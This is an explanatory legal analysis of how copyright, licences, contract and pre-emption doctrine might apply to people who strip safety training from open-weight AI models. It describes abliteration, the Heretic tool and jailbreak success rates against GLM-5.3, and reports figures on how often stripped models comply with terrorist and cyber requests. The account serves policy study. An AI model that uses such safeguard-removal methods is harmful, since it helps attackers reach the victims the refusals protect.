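# Legal tools against people who remove safety training from open-weight AI models

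## What is removed from a model, and who takes part

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that its developer publishes as a file, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for working ransomware. Anyone who has the file can undo that training and share the altered copy, and thousands of such copies now circulate. Several bodies of law might apply to the people responsible: copyright and the licences built on it, the rules against breaking digital locks, computer-crime statutes, negligence, and the newer laws on AI. Most of these laws predate the practice. The *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed survey of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says it is unclear who should be held responsible for an open-weight model that someone has modified for harm.

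### Weights, safety training and release

The file consists mainly of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that a model uses to turn an input into an output. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* likens them to the knobs and dials on a machine. Training sets the weights. A developer first trains the model on a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then trains it further on how to respond to people. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse or deflect harmful requests. Both stages change the same weights, so an open-weight model's refusals are part of the file itself. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add separate filters that check each request and answer, but those filters are not included when someone downloads the model.

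How much control the developer keeps depends on where the model runs. People who use ChatGPT or Claude send their requests to the company's machines, so the company can watch for misuse, close an account, repair a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights can do none of this for the published copies. Bengio and colleagues explain that nobody can roll back all the existing copies. A hosting site can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but it can't make people adopt it.

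A developer can lose control of a model's safeguards within days of releasing its weights, as happened in August 2026. On 14 August the Chinese laboratory Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company decided to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Three days later a start-up named Abliteration announced a version with the refusals removed, which it said kept the original's reasoning and programming ability, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026).

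Stripping means altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses. People do it by training the model further or by editing the weights directly. One common family of editing methods is called abliteration, and the start-up is named after it. Neither approach now requires expert skill or much money. Researchers are working on weights that resist such changes, but nobody has a dependable defence yet.

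### How common stripped models are

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had used Heretic, a free program that automates the removal of safety training, to strip Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware (the report also ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. In tests that the newspaper ran with Alice, an AI safety company, a stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 produced code for stealing credit card details. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release the year before, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times.

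Both figures come from the toolmaker, and the second counts 13 million downloads, not people. Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, publishes the number of downloads but not the number of users. One person may download the same model many times, for example each time they rent a new machine to run it. The count can also understate the number of users, since a company can download a model once and serve it to many customers.

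Independent counts put the number of stripped models in the thousands, but their totals differ. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, put the number on Hugging Face in July 2026 at more than 6,500, based on labels such as "abliterated" and "uncensored". NPR had found over 6,000 abliterated models there at the end of May, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) is the most detailed census and covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It reports 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 repackaged versions, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. These totals are approximate because a language model did the sorting and the company did not measure its error rate.

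The census also gives a rough check on Weidmann's figure of 3,500 models made with Heretic by May. Modifiers published about 89 original stripped models a month before Heretic appeared in late 2025 and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards, so there is little doubt that production grew. The later rate adds up to about 1,500 originals by early March, counting all methods. For Heretic alone to account for 3,500 by May, either production must have risen sharply in the spring or the figure must include repackaged copies.

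### What stripped models do differently

Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation in London, has tested how stripped models respond to requests for help with violence. On 1 July, its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) presented the pilot run of a benchmark that put nearly 2,500 prompts drawn from real terrorist uses to 27 leading models and graded the responses. Each prompt was a single question, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. Across all the models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. Two of the 27 were stripped models, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

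The pilot was small. It used only English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. If the testers spread the prompts evenly, each stripped model answered only about ninety prompts. But the result fits earlier and broader work. Sokhansanj tested a selection of models with prompts about election disinformation, criminal instruction and evading regulations. Unaltered models complied with 18.8% of unsafe requests and modified ones with 74.1% on average.

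Untouched models also comply with some harmful requests, which complicates matters for a court. In the pilot, around a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds, and presenting an identical request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its existing safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Stokel-Walker reports that when they removed the model's restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. The researchers have an interest in the comparison because they work for Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai's and reports that the same attacks failed against its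 own. Still, anyone who blames a particular harm on stripping must address the possibility that the original model would have given the same answer. A model can also comply but give a wrong answer that doesn't help the attacker.

### Toolmakers, modifiers, distributors and end users

Between the developer's release and a harmful act there may be four different people, and most legal rules apply to only some of them.

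A toolmaker publishes software that removes safety training from models. Weidmann is the best-known example. A toolmaker need not copy or alter anyone's model, because other people run the software. In practice the roles overlap, and Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had stripped the safety training from Google's Gemma 4 himself within 90 minutes of its release.

A modifier strips the safety training from a particular model. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 modifiers on Hugging Face, 61% of whom had published only one stripped model. Some modifiers presumably keep their stripped models on their own machines, so a count of published models misses them.

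Distributors post, host or sell stripped models, or sell access to them. They are mostly different people from the modifiers. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 accounts that repackage stripped models, and only 24% of modifiers also did so. Repackaging is far more concentrated than stripping, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the repackaged copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models persist elsewhere, which suggests that a single removal has limited effect. Hugging Face is itself a distributor, because it hosts the files. So is the start-up Abliteration, whose customers send requests to its service and don't need to hold the weights. A court can usually do much more about such a seller than about an anonymous uploader, because the seller has a name and a bank account and can switch the service off.

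The end user is whoever uses the stripped model, lawfully or not. Less is known about end users than about anyone else involved, because a downloaded model runs on a private computer, needs no internet connection and sends no usage data to anyone. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. NPR cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum where one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted help with scam calls. Software built around stripped models provides a little more evidence. 10a Labs classed 25% of 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub as explicitly malicious, meaning that they were designed for things like fraud or malware, and the rest as ambiguous.

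A rule against unauthorised copying may apply to a modifier or a distributor but not to the toolmaker. A ban on lock-breaking tools targets the toolmaker. A fraud statute applies first to the end user, and to the others only if they helped in a way that the law treats as blameworthy, which often depends on what they knew. The original developer, the company or laboratory that trained and released the unaltered model, has none of these four roles. It could be a claimant and, on some legal theories, also a defendant.

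### Why people strip models

Many people who remove safety training from models, or use models without it, have ordinary reasons, most clearly in security work. A tester who has permission to attack a company's network needs much the same code as a criminal, so a model that refuses to write it for criminals will often refuse testers too. Fasano and colleagues are alarmed by GLM-5.3 but accept that its abilities can also help defenders. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help to catch bad actors, and Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said that police might use one to simulate possible attacks.

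Research is another reason people remove safety training, and it contributed a good deal to the technique. Andrew Arditi and his colleagues showed in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about the models people have since made using that finding.

Another motive is irritation with models that refuse innocuous requests. Abliteration appears to have aimed its product at developers who are tired of over-cautious commercial models, as 商傳媒 reported. The company's sales page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists its intended customers as red teams (people who attack a system to test it), trust-and-safety staff, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors, but this is not evidence of who actually buys the product. The company says its models will not write text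 involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. A stripped model may therefore still refuse some requests, and a seller who has kept some refusals has chosen not to keep the others.

Weidmann objects to safety training on political grounds. He calls it censorship, compares a model to a search engine, and told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power becomes permanent. Critics answer that removing refusals for private use is quite different from giving the result to everyone. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, grants that determined criminals could remove a model's safety training themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that distributing such models free on a mass scale is different.

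These reasons matter more under some laws than others. If an offence requires a criminal purpose, a genuine security tester has a strong answer to the charge. A distributor who advertises a model as "built for offensive cybersecurity", as one uploader of a GLM-5.3 derivative did, has a weaker one, although the phrase can also describe authorised testing. If a licence forbids the alteration outright, a good motive may make no difference.

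### Private claims, regulators and prosecutions

Any of these people can face a private claim, action by a regulator or a prosecution, which differ in who starts the case and what that party must prove. In a private claim, a person or company that has suffered a legal wrong sues whoever caused it. The claimant must have standing, meaning a legal entitlement to bring that claim, and must normally show that its version of events is more likely than not to be true. If it wins, the court can award compensation or order the defendant to stop. A regulator is a public body that enforces particular statutes. It can typically demand documents, order changes and impose or seek fines, often without waiting for a victim to complain, but it has no power over people or conduct outside those statutes. The state normally brings a prosecution. The prosecutor must prove every element of a defined offence beyond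 reasonable doubt, usually including what the accused knew or intended, and a conviction can mean prison. Some statutes allow more than one kind of action. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law in the United States, provides for prosecutions and also lets some victims sue. A single stripped model could in principle lead to all three, with the original developer suing a distributor over the licence, a regulator investigating the company that sells access, and a prosecutor charging the end user who wrote ransomware with it.

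## Whether anyone owns model weights

A developer that wants to use copyright against people who remove its model's safety training must first own a copyright in something they copied. American law gives a copyright owner control over copying, distribution and altered versions. If the developer owns a copyright in the weights, a modifier who edits them and a distributor who posts the result would both need its permission, which a copyright licence grants, usually with conditions. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that AI developers may have nothing to license, because copyright probably does not cover model weights. If they are right, a claim under anti-circumvention law would also fail, because that law applies only to locks on copyrighted works.

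Whether anyone owns model weights is still an open question. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no settled precedent, though they think weights are unlikely to qualify.

### The American test applied to weights

US copyright protects original expression that a human author has fixed in a lasting form. Weights meet the fixation requirement because they are stored in a file. Originality requires only a little creativity, but the Supreme Court held in Feist v. Rural Telephone (1991) that labour and expense cannot replace that creativity. A laboratory's spending on training therefore does not give it a copyright in the weights.

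Human authorship is harder to show. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington refused copyright protection for an image because the claimant had listed a machine as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. The claimant had also argued that he owned the image as an employer owns its employees' work. The court rejected this because, as the blogger Ham explains, an employer can't own the copyright in a work that has no human author. So a laboratory can't acquire a copyright in weights merely by employing the people who ran the training. At least one of them must have been an author, and the court did not decide how much a person has to contribute when a machine does part of the work.

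Henderson and Lemley apply the Copyright Office's guidance on AI-generated text and pictures to model weights. The Office requires a human to have had "creative control" over the work, and it compares a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley see training as similar, because engineers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of weights. Researchers who want a model with a particular political outlook can collect examples of that outlook and train the model until its answers match, but they still don't decide what any given weight should be.

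Even if a court did find a human author, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act would still bar copyright in any procedure, process, system or method of operation, whatever form it takes. Weights are in effect such a procedure, so Henderson and Lemley regard them as functional and outside copyright for this reason too.

Henderson and Lemley acknowledge an awkward comparison with object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs. Object code is functional and almost nobody can read it, yet copying it wholesale infringes copyright, as a federal appeals court held in Apple v. Franklin (1983). People who download a model also copy it wholesale. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code carries the programmer's expression in another form, because a compiler translates it from source code the programmer wrote by hand, whereas weights have no human-written original.

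### The case for ownership

A developer's best reply is that people shape a model much as a photographer shapes a photograph. In Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (1884), the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him and arranged the costume and lighting, even though a camera made the image. A developer likewise selects data, designs the architecture, tests the result and retrains the model until it behaves as the developer wants.

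The analogy is plausible, but it has two weaknesses. First, engineers make most of these choices to improve performance, and courts deny protection to the parts of a program that its function dictates. Second, repeated attempts to steer a machine have not persuaded the Copyright Office. In 2023 it refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image whose maker said he had used at least 624 prompts, unless he disclaimed the AI-generated part. The photographer argument would be more persuasive for a small model that a few people tuned by hand to write in a distinctive style than for a general model trained on much of the web.

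Weights arguably fit the Copyright Act's definition of a computer program, which is instructions for a computer to use, directly or indirectly, to bring about a result. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes weights as instructions to a machine and likens them to object code, though it does so to argue that they deserve less protection as free speech. But copyright protects a program only if it is someone's original work, so the developer would still have to show that a human authored the weights.

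Copyright can also protect a compilation, which is a creative selection or arrangement of material that may belong to others. Henderson and Lemley doubt that automatically filtering nearly everything available on the internet is creative enough, though careful hand-selection might be. Even then, the protection would cover the selection, and a person who copies the weights doesn't get a list of the chosen documents or anything from which they could readily reconstruct one.

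A developer could, in theory, write its own texts, train the model until it memorised them, and claim that every copy of the weights reproduces those texts. Henderson and Lemley think this is technically dubious and unwise, because authors and publishers who sue AI companies make much the same argument about their own books.

A model's download page often includes documentation and short pieces of code written by people. Copyright can protect those, and a distributor who reposts the whole package may infringe it. The remedy would be modest, because the distributor could write new documentation, and Henderson and Lemley note that the software that runs a set of weights is usually simple to rewrite.

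### Whether safety training adds protectable expression

Safety training may involve more deliberate human writing than any other stage. Staff may draft principles, sample conversations and example refusals, and copyright can protect each of these as text. But a modifier who downloads the weights receives only the numerical changes that training on these texts produced, not the texts themselves. A model stripped of its safety training may still occasionally repeat a staff member's phrase, but US law doesn't protect short phrases, and a rule such as "refuse requests for ransomware" is an idea that anyone may use. The developer would have a stronger copyright claim if the model had memorised a long passage word for word.

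A model stripped of its safety training infringes copyright only if it still contains protected expression. If the safety training were the only protected part, a modifier who removed it more thoroughly would leave less protected material in the model. The developer would have to base its claim on the unmodified copy that the modifier downloaded, but a developer that publishes its weights has normally authorised that copy.

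### Ownership in the European Union and the United Kingdom

EU copyright law protects a computer program that is its author's own intellectual creation, but not the ideas and principles behind it. The EU's Court of Justice held in SAS Institute v. World Programming (2012) that a program's functionality is not protected expression. Weights face much the same objections under EU law as in the United States. Shao (2025), in *欧盟人工智能大模型的知识产权保护路径及中国方案*, a study of EU protection for large models, concludes that copyright suits neither the nature of a model nor the protection it needs. Shao considers patents slightly more suitable because the European Patent Office has adapted its examination standards for AI inventions, but a patent would cover a model only in particular applications.

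The EU also has a separate database right, which the United States lacks, but it probably doesn't cover model weights. The right rewards substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. A database is defined as a collection of independent items that a user can access individually, whereas a single weight means nothing without the others. The Court of Justice held in British Horseracing Board v. William Hill (2004) that only investment in finding and checking existing data counts, not investment in creating data. Training creates the weights, so the investment in it wouldn't count. A developer may well have a database right in its training data, but a modifier doesn't need that data. The right is also generally confined to makers with a base in the EU, so it would do little for Meta or Z.ai.

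Developers have a better argument under British law. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates without a human author. The author is taken to be whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation, which could fairly describe an AI laboratory. The developer would still have to show that weights are a literary work, a category that includes computer programs, and that they are original. It is unclear how a work without a human author can meet the originality test, which requires an intellectual creation. In December 2024 the government consulted on abolishing the rule.

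### Other people's works inside the weights

The best-known European rulings on weights concern whether a model contains copies of other people's works, not whether anyone owns the weights. If a model does contain such copies, photographers or songwriters may have a claim against whoever copies it, but the developer doesn't gain a copyright of its own.

In the English case Getty Images v. Stability AI, the picture agency Getty sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, which also ended its claim to a database right in its own collection. That left the claim of secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that someone else made. The High Court rejected it on 4 November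 2025. The judge said that the weights stored none of Getty's pictures and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", in a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory reproduces.

Getty had not argued that the model stored its pictures. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* identifies the main question on appeal as whether a model must contain an actual copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. The trial judge gave permission to appeal in December 2025 because the point was "both novel and important", according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, and Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026. A reversal would matter most for open-weight models because, as Taylor Wessing (2026) notes, only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings weights into the United Kingdom; the web version runs on servers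 abroad.

The Munich Regional Court reached the opposite result a week after the High Court's judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the model's answers and found the lyrics too long and complex for the matches to be coincidence. It concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that storing them as probabilities made no difference, according to PwC's *LG München*. An appeal was pending in April 2026 (Förster, 2026). The court took the same view on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, and compared a model to compressed files such as JPEGs and MP3s, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

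The Suno ruling conflicts with Getty, but less directly than The Freelance suggests. GEMA had shown that the models reproduced its songs, whereas Getty had not argued that the model stored its works.

American courts have not yet decided when weights count as a copy of a work they were trained on. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find a copy only where someone can extract the work without much difficulty. (Lemley, who also co-wrote the argument against copyright in weights, has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.) One decision already bears on people who reuse models. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), the court refused to dismiss the claims against a defendant that had downloaded and used a trained model, because the artists had plausibly alleged that protected material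 remained in it (Cline Williams, *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

A songwriter or novelist might therefore have a copyright claim against the distributor of a stripped model even if the developer has none. But the claim would not depend on the removal of the refusals, so it would also apply to people who share the unaltered model and to the developer.

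Copyright suits by authors could also weaken a developer's claim to own its weights. The developer's natural defence to such a suit is that the weights hold learned patterns and no one's expression. If the developer later claimed the weights as its own expression, a modifier's lawyer could quote that defence against it. If the developer lost to the authors, section 103(a) of the US Copyright Act would deny it protection for any part of the model that used their work unlawfully.

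### Trade secrets and unfair competition

Companies that keep their weights private can rely on trade secrecy instead. Wu and Zheng (2026), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write that it appeals to AI companies because it covers many kinds of information, arises automatically and requires no disclosure. But it protects only information that is kept secret, so it doesn't cover weights that a developer lets anyone download.

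Wu and Zheng describe a Chinese case over a recommendation algorithm in which the defendant argued that the underlying model was already public. The court protected the algorithm anyway. By the same logic, a developer's unpublished data and training methods can stay protected after it publishes the weights, but someone can modify the model without them.

China has gone further in protecting the parameters themselves. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, trained a model to turn users' photographs and videos into cartoon characters, partly on drawings it obtained from artists. A rival app called B612 then launched a similar effect. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models highly identical in architecture and internal data, and B612's operator, Yiruike, offered no evidence of substantial differences. On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a judgment for Douyin under the general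 clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not copyright law, as National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports.

The court's reasoning fits the commercial value of weights much better than copyright does. The court found that Douyin had invested heavily in the model, which brought it income and a competitive advantage, and that Yiruike had used the architecture and parameters without permission, in breach of the industry's accepted ethics. This reasoning did not require identifying an author, and a Chinese developer might try it against a company that sells access to a version of the developer's model with the safety training removed.

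Two of those facts would usually be missing, though. An open-weight developer has given the public permission to use its weights, often with few conditions, whereas Douyin had given Yiruike no permission. And a hobbyist who posts a model stripped of its safety training for free is hardly a business rival. The claim would be most plausible against a commercial seller who ignored a restrictive licence. American developers have no obvious equivalent, because federal copyright law often overrides state-law claims that are essentially about copying.

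### Meta's claim to LLaMA

Meta asserted ownership of model weights in 2023. It had offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers that February, and someone leaked the files within about a week. On 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice about a repository that helped people download them. The contractor listed LLaMA among content in which Meta was "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" and asked GitHub to remove access (Meta, 2023).

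GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, the original and its copies. It said it did so because the network had more than a hundred repositories and the sender alleged that all or most of the copies infringed to the same extent. The number of repositories is therefore weak evidence of the strength of Meta's claim. The contractor swore, under penalty of perjury, only that it had authority to act for the owner of an allegedly infringed right. It didn't explain why the weights qualified for copyright, and GitHub's note doesn't discuss the point.

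According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually stopped sending such requests as the model spread and recipients began to contest them. No court ruled on whether Meta owned the weights. Meta was also in a better position than most developers today, because it had not released LLaMA to the public and could at least say that the people sharing the model had never had permission.

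## Licences and acceptable use policies

Most of the people who shared Meta's leaked LLaMA files in 2023 had not agreed to any terms, so Meta could rely only on copyright against them. Developers who publish weights today usually attach a licence. A licence gives permission, but it can also be a contract, which a court may enforce even if the developer owns no copyright in the weights. Some licences include an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses of the model. A developer that sues someone under such a licence for removing safety training must show that the person agreed to the licence and that it forbids the removal. The developer must also persuade the court that federal copyright law does not preempt the claim, and seek a remedy that the court can grant and that would be useful.

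### Whether downloading makes a contract

Henderson and Lemley point out that anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official pages must first click to accept the licence. American courts generally enforce agreements made this way, even if the person did not read the terms.

Courts are less willing to enforce terms that users did not have to accept. In Specht v. Netscape (2002), a federal appeals court refused to bind people who had downloaded free software from a page where the terms appeared only below the download button. In Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), another refused to bind a shopper to terms behind a link that he had no particular reason to notice. Many AI use policies are even less visible. Chae and colleagues found that only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a use policy that was mentioned on the model's page or in its licence. Alibaba publishes a usage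 policy for its Qwen models, but neither the model pages nor the licences refer to it, so a user could easily download a model without learning that the policy exists.

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy, including people who never clicked to accept it. A court might enforce this against a person who knew about the policy and used the model anyway, but is much less likely to enforce it against someone who received the weights with no terms attached. Meta lost a related argument in January 2024, when a California court held that Meta's terms did not stop the data company Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in.

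### What the terms forbid

Most leading open-weight models have licences that do not ban removing safety training. Chae and colleagues counted the licences of 500 leading models on 11 January 2026 and found that 61.4% were permissive, meaning they allow almost any use and alteration. Another 17.8% of the models had custom licences with use policies, such as Meta's. Google's Gemma models, which made up 3.4%, had a separate use policy.

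| Terms | Effect on stripping | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 licence and policy | Forbids removing safety measures or helping others to do so | Part of the 17.8% |
| Gemma's older terms | Forbid attempts to override or circumvent safety filters | 3.4% |
| RAIL licences | Forbid listed harmful uses, but generally not the removal of refusals | Part of the 17.8% |
| Apache 2.0 | Allows it; distributors must keep notices and mark changed files | 44.6% |
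| MIT | Allows it; distributors must keep the copyright notice | 12.6% |

Meta's policy has the clearest ban on removing safety measures. Users agree not to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures" or facilitate doing so. Henderson and Lemley found the same wording in the terms for Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024. Llama 2's policy has no such clause, so Meta would have to rely on other terms against someone who removes that model's safety training.

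Even Meta's clause has a drafting problem, because it appears in a list of things that people agree not to use Llama 4 to do. Read literally, it forbids using Llama to remove safety measures, but someone modifying Llama uses other software to remove them. California courts can resolve a real ambiguity against the party that wrote the contract, which here is Meta. But the literal reading would probably fail, because the same clause also bans enabling "functionality disabled by Meta", which makes sense only if it concerns Llama itself.

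Google's older wording gives someone who modifies a model a slightly stronger defence, because "safety filter" could mean a separate program that checks requests and answers, not behaviour trained into the weights. But Google's policy also forbade deliberately driving the model to act against the policy, which covers much of what people do with models stripped of their safety training. The question matters less for newer models, because Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in 2026. Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, therefore broke no licence term by stripping Gemma 4.

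Responsible AI licences (RAILs) restrict how people use a model. The BigScience research project used one for its BLOOM language model, and an early version of Stable Diffusion came with another. Removing the safety training from a RAIL-licensed model to study it might not breach the licence, but then using the model for a forbidden purpose does.

Permissive licences come from open-source software, where the accepted definition rules out discrimination against any field of use. Chae and colleagues explain that a developer can't just publish a use policy beside an Apache 2.0 licence, because the licence already grants a broad right to use and alter the work and lists the conditions for redistributing it. A separate ban on some uses contradicts that grant. The grant is also irrevocable unless the user breaks the licence's own terms, so the developer can't withdraw it when a copy without the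 safety training appears.

### Breach of contract or copyright infringement

Someone who modifies a model in breach of its licence may infringe copyright as well as breach a contract, depending on whether the term they broke is a condition or a covenant. A condition limits the permission the licence grants, so anyone who breaks it is copying without permission. A covenant is a promise that accompanies the permission, so breaking it is only a breach of contract.

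Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008) is the leading case for developers. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. A company copied some of its files into a commercial product but left out the credits and the description of changes that the licence required. Although Jacobsen charged nothing for the software, the appeals court held that these requirements were conditions, largely because the licence allowed copying "provided that" users met them.

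MDY v. Blizzard (2010), which matters more for AI, limited when breaking a licence term counts as copyright infringement. MDY sold a program called Glider, which played the early levels of World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard's terms banned such programs, and it argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed. It held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the forbidden act also falls within the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or making altered versions, and that playing with a bot does not. Blizzard's terms also barred players from making altered versions of the game without consent, and the court said that doing so would infringe.

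Someone who removes a model's safety training makes an altered copy of the weights, so Meta could argue that its ban on removing safety measures limits the licence's permission to modify the model. Its ban on fraud is more like Blizzard's ban on bots, because a person who writes scam messages with an unaltered model makes only copies that the licence already allows.

The wording of Meta's licence helps the company less. The grant covers "intellectual property or other rights owned by Meta", as quoted in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum. The duty to follow the use policy comes in a separate clause, without the "provided that" used in the Jacobsen licence, and the Ninth Circuit treats ambiguous terms as covenants. But the licence lets Meta terminate the agreement after a breach, and anyone who kept copying the model after that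 would have no permission to do so.

Meta's acceptable use policy withholds the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. If they remove a model's safety training, they can't have broken a licence condition, because Meta did not grant them a licence.

Meta would have a copyright infringement claim against someone who modifies Llama only if copyright protects the model's weights, which is doubtful. Even if it does, Meta's standard terms make users the owners of the modifications they create, as between themselves and Meta. A modifier who published only the changes, for others to apply to their own copies of Llama, would therefore be distributing little or nothing that Meta could claim.

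### Whether copyright law blocks the contract claim

If the weights have no copyright, the developer can still sue for breach of contract, but federal law may pre-empt, or override, that claim. Contract law is state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act blocks state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts usually ask whether the claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim, and they disagree about whether a contractual promise is enough.

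In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence for material that it assumed copyright did not protect. ProCD sold telephone listings on disc under a licence that banned commercial use, and Matthew Zeidenberg put the listings online for profit. The court reasoned that copyright applies to everyone, whereas a contract affects only those who agree to it. Henderson and Lemley quote a 2017 review by the legal scholar Guy Rub, who counted five appeals courts that took this view: the Fifth, Seventh, Ninth, Eleventh and Federal Circuits.

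The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached the opposite conclusion in Genius v. Google (2022). Genius published song lyrics that its users had transcribed but that it didn't own, and accused Google of copying them in breach of Genius's terms. The court held that Genius was trying to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law, and blocked the claim. Henderson and Lemley say the Sixth Circuit and "perhaps" the Ninth take the same approach.

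The doubt about the Ninth Circuit matters most for Llama, because Meta's licence specifies California law and courts. In X v. Bright Data, a 2024 California ruling, Judge William Alsup blocked X's claims over the collection of public posts from its site. He relied on a different form of pre-emption, which bars state-law claims that obstruct the purposes of federal law. He thought X was using standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, to build a private copyright system over material it did not own. A developer that uses a mass licence to control uncopyrightable weights is open to the same criticism.

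Henderson and Lemley think copyright law is less likely to preempt bans on harmful use than bans on competition. A term against impersonating people protects privacy, and one against writing malware protects public safety, which are interests that copyright does not protect. They note that Judge Alsup said privacy laws should survive preemption.

A ban on stripping safety training is more vulnerable to pre-emption than a ban on fraud, because it restricts the making of altered versions, which copyright law already covers. To win an infringement claim under MDY, Meta would stress that stripping creates an altered copy, but to save its contract claim from pre-emption, it would need to argue that the ban's real subject is safety. It can plead the two claims as alternatives, but the modifier's lawyer would use each argument against the other.

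An older case, Vault v. Quaid (1988), should also worry developers. Vault sold discs that stopped people from copying the programs on them, and its licence banned taking its software apart. Quaid took it apart anyway and sold a program that defeated the protection. The Fifth Circuit refused to enforce the ban because the Louisiana statute that supported it conflicted with federal copyright law. Because the ruling depended on that statute, it doesn't settle whether a similar ban in an ordinary contract is enforceable.

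Pre-emption is a problem specific to US law. The EU's Court of Justice held in Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015) that the owner of a database protected by neither copyright nor the database right may still limit its use by contract, subject to national law. The ruling favours a developer whose licence is governed by the law of an EU country.

### What a court could order

A developer that wins a contract claim may get very little money. Contract damages compensate for loss, and a company that gives its model away has lost no sale when someone removes the safety training. It might cite harm to its reputation or the cost of responding, but it would have to prove the amount and show that the breach caused it. A court order to stop distributing the model would be more useful. Courts grant such orders when money would not be an adequate remedy, but an order against one uploader would not affect copies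 that other people hold.

Copyright would give a developer much stronger remedies than a contract claim. An American court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, without proof of loss, if the owner registered the work in time. A copyright owner can also send formal takedown notices to hosting sites. A developer with only a breach of contract claim can ask a site to remove a model, but it can't properly use the copyright procedure.

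### Copies from people who are not the developer

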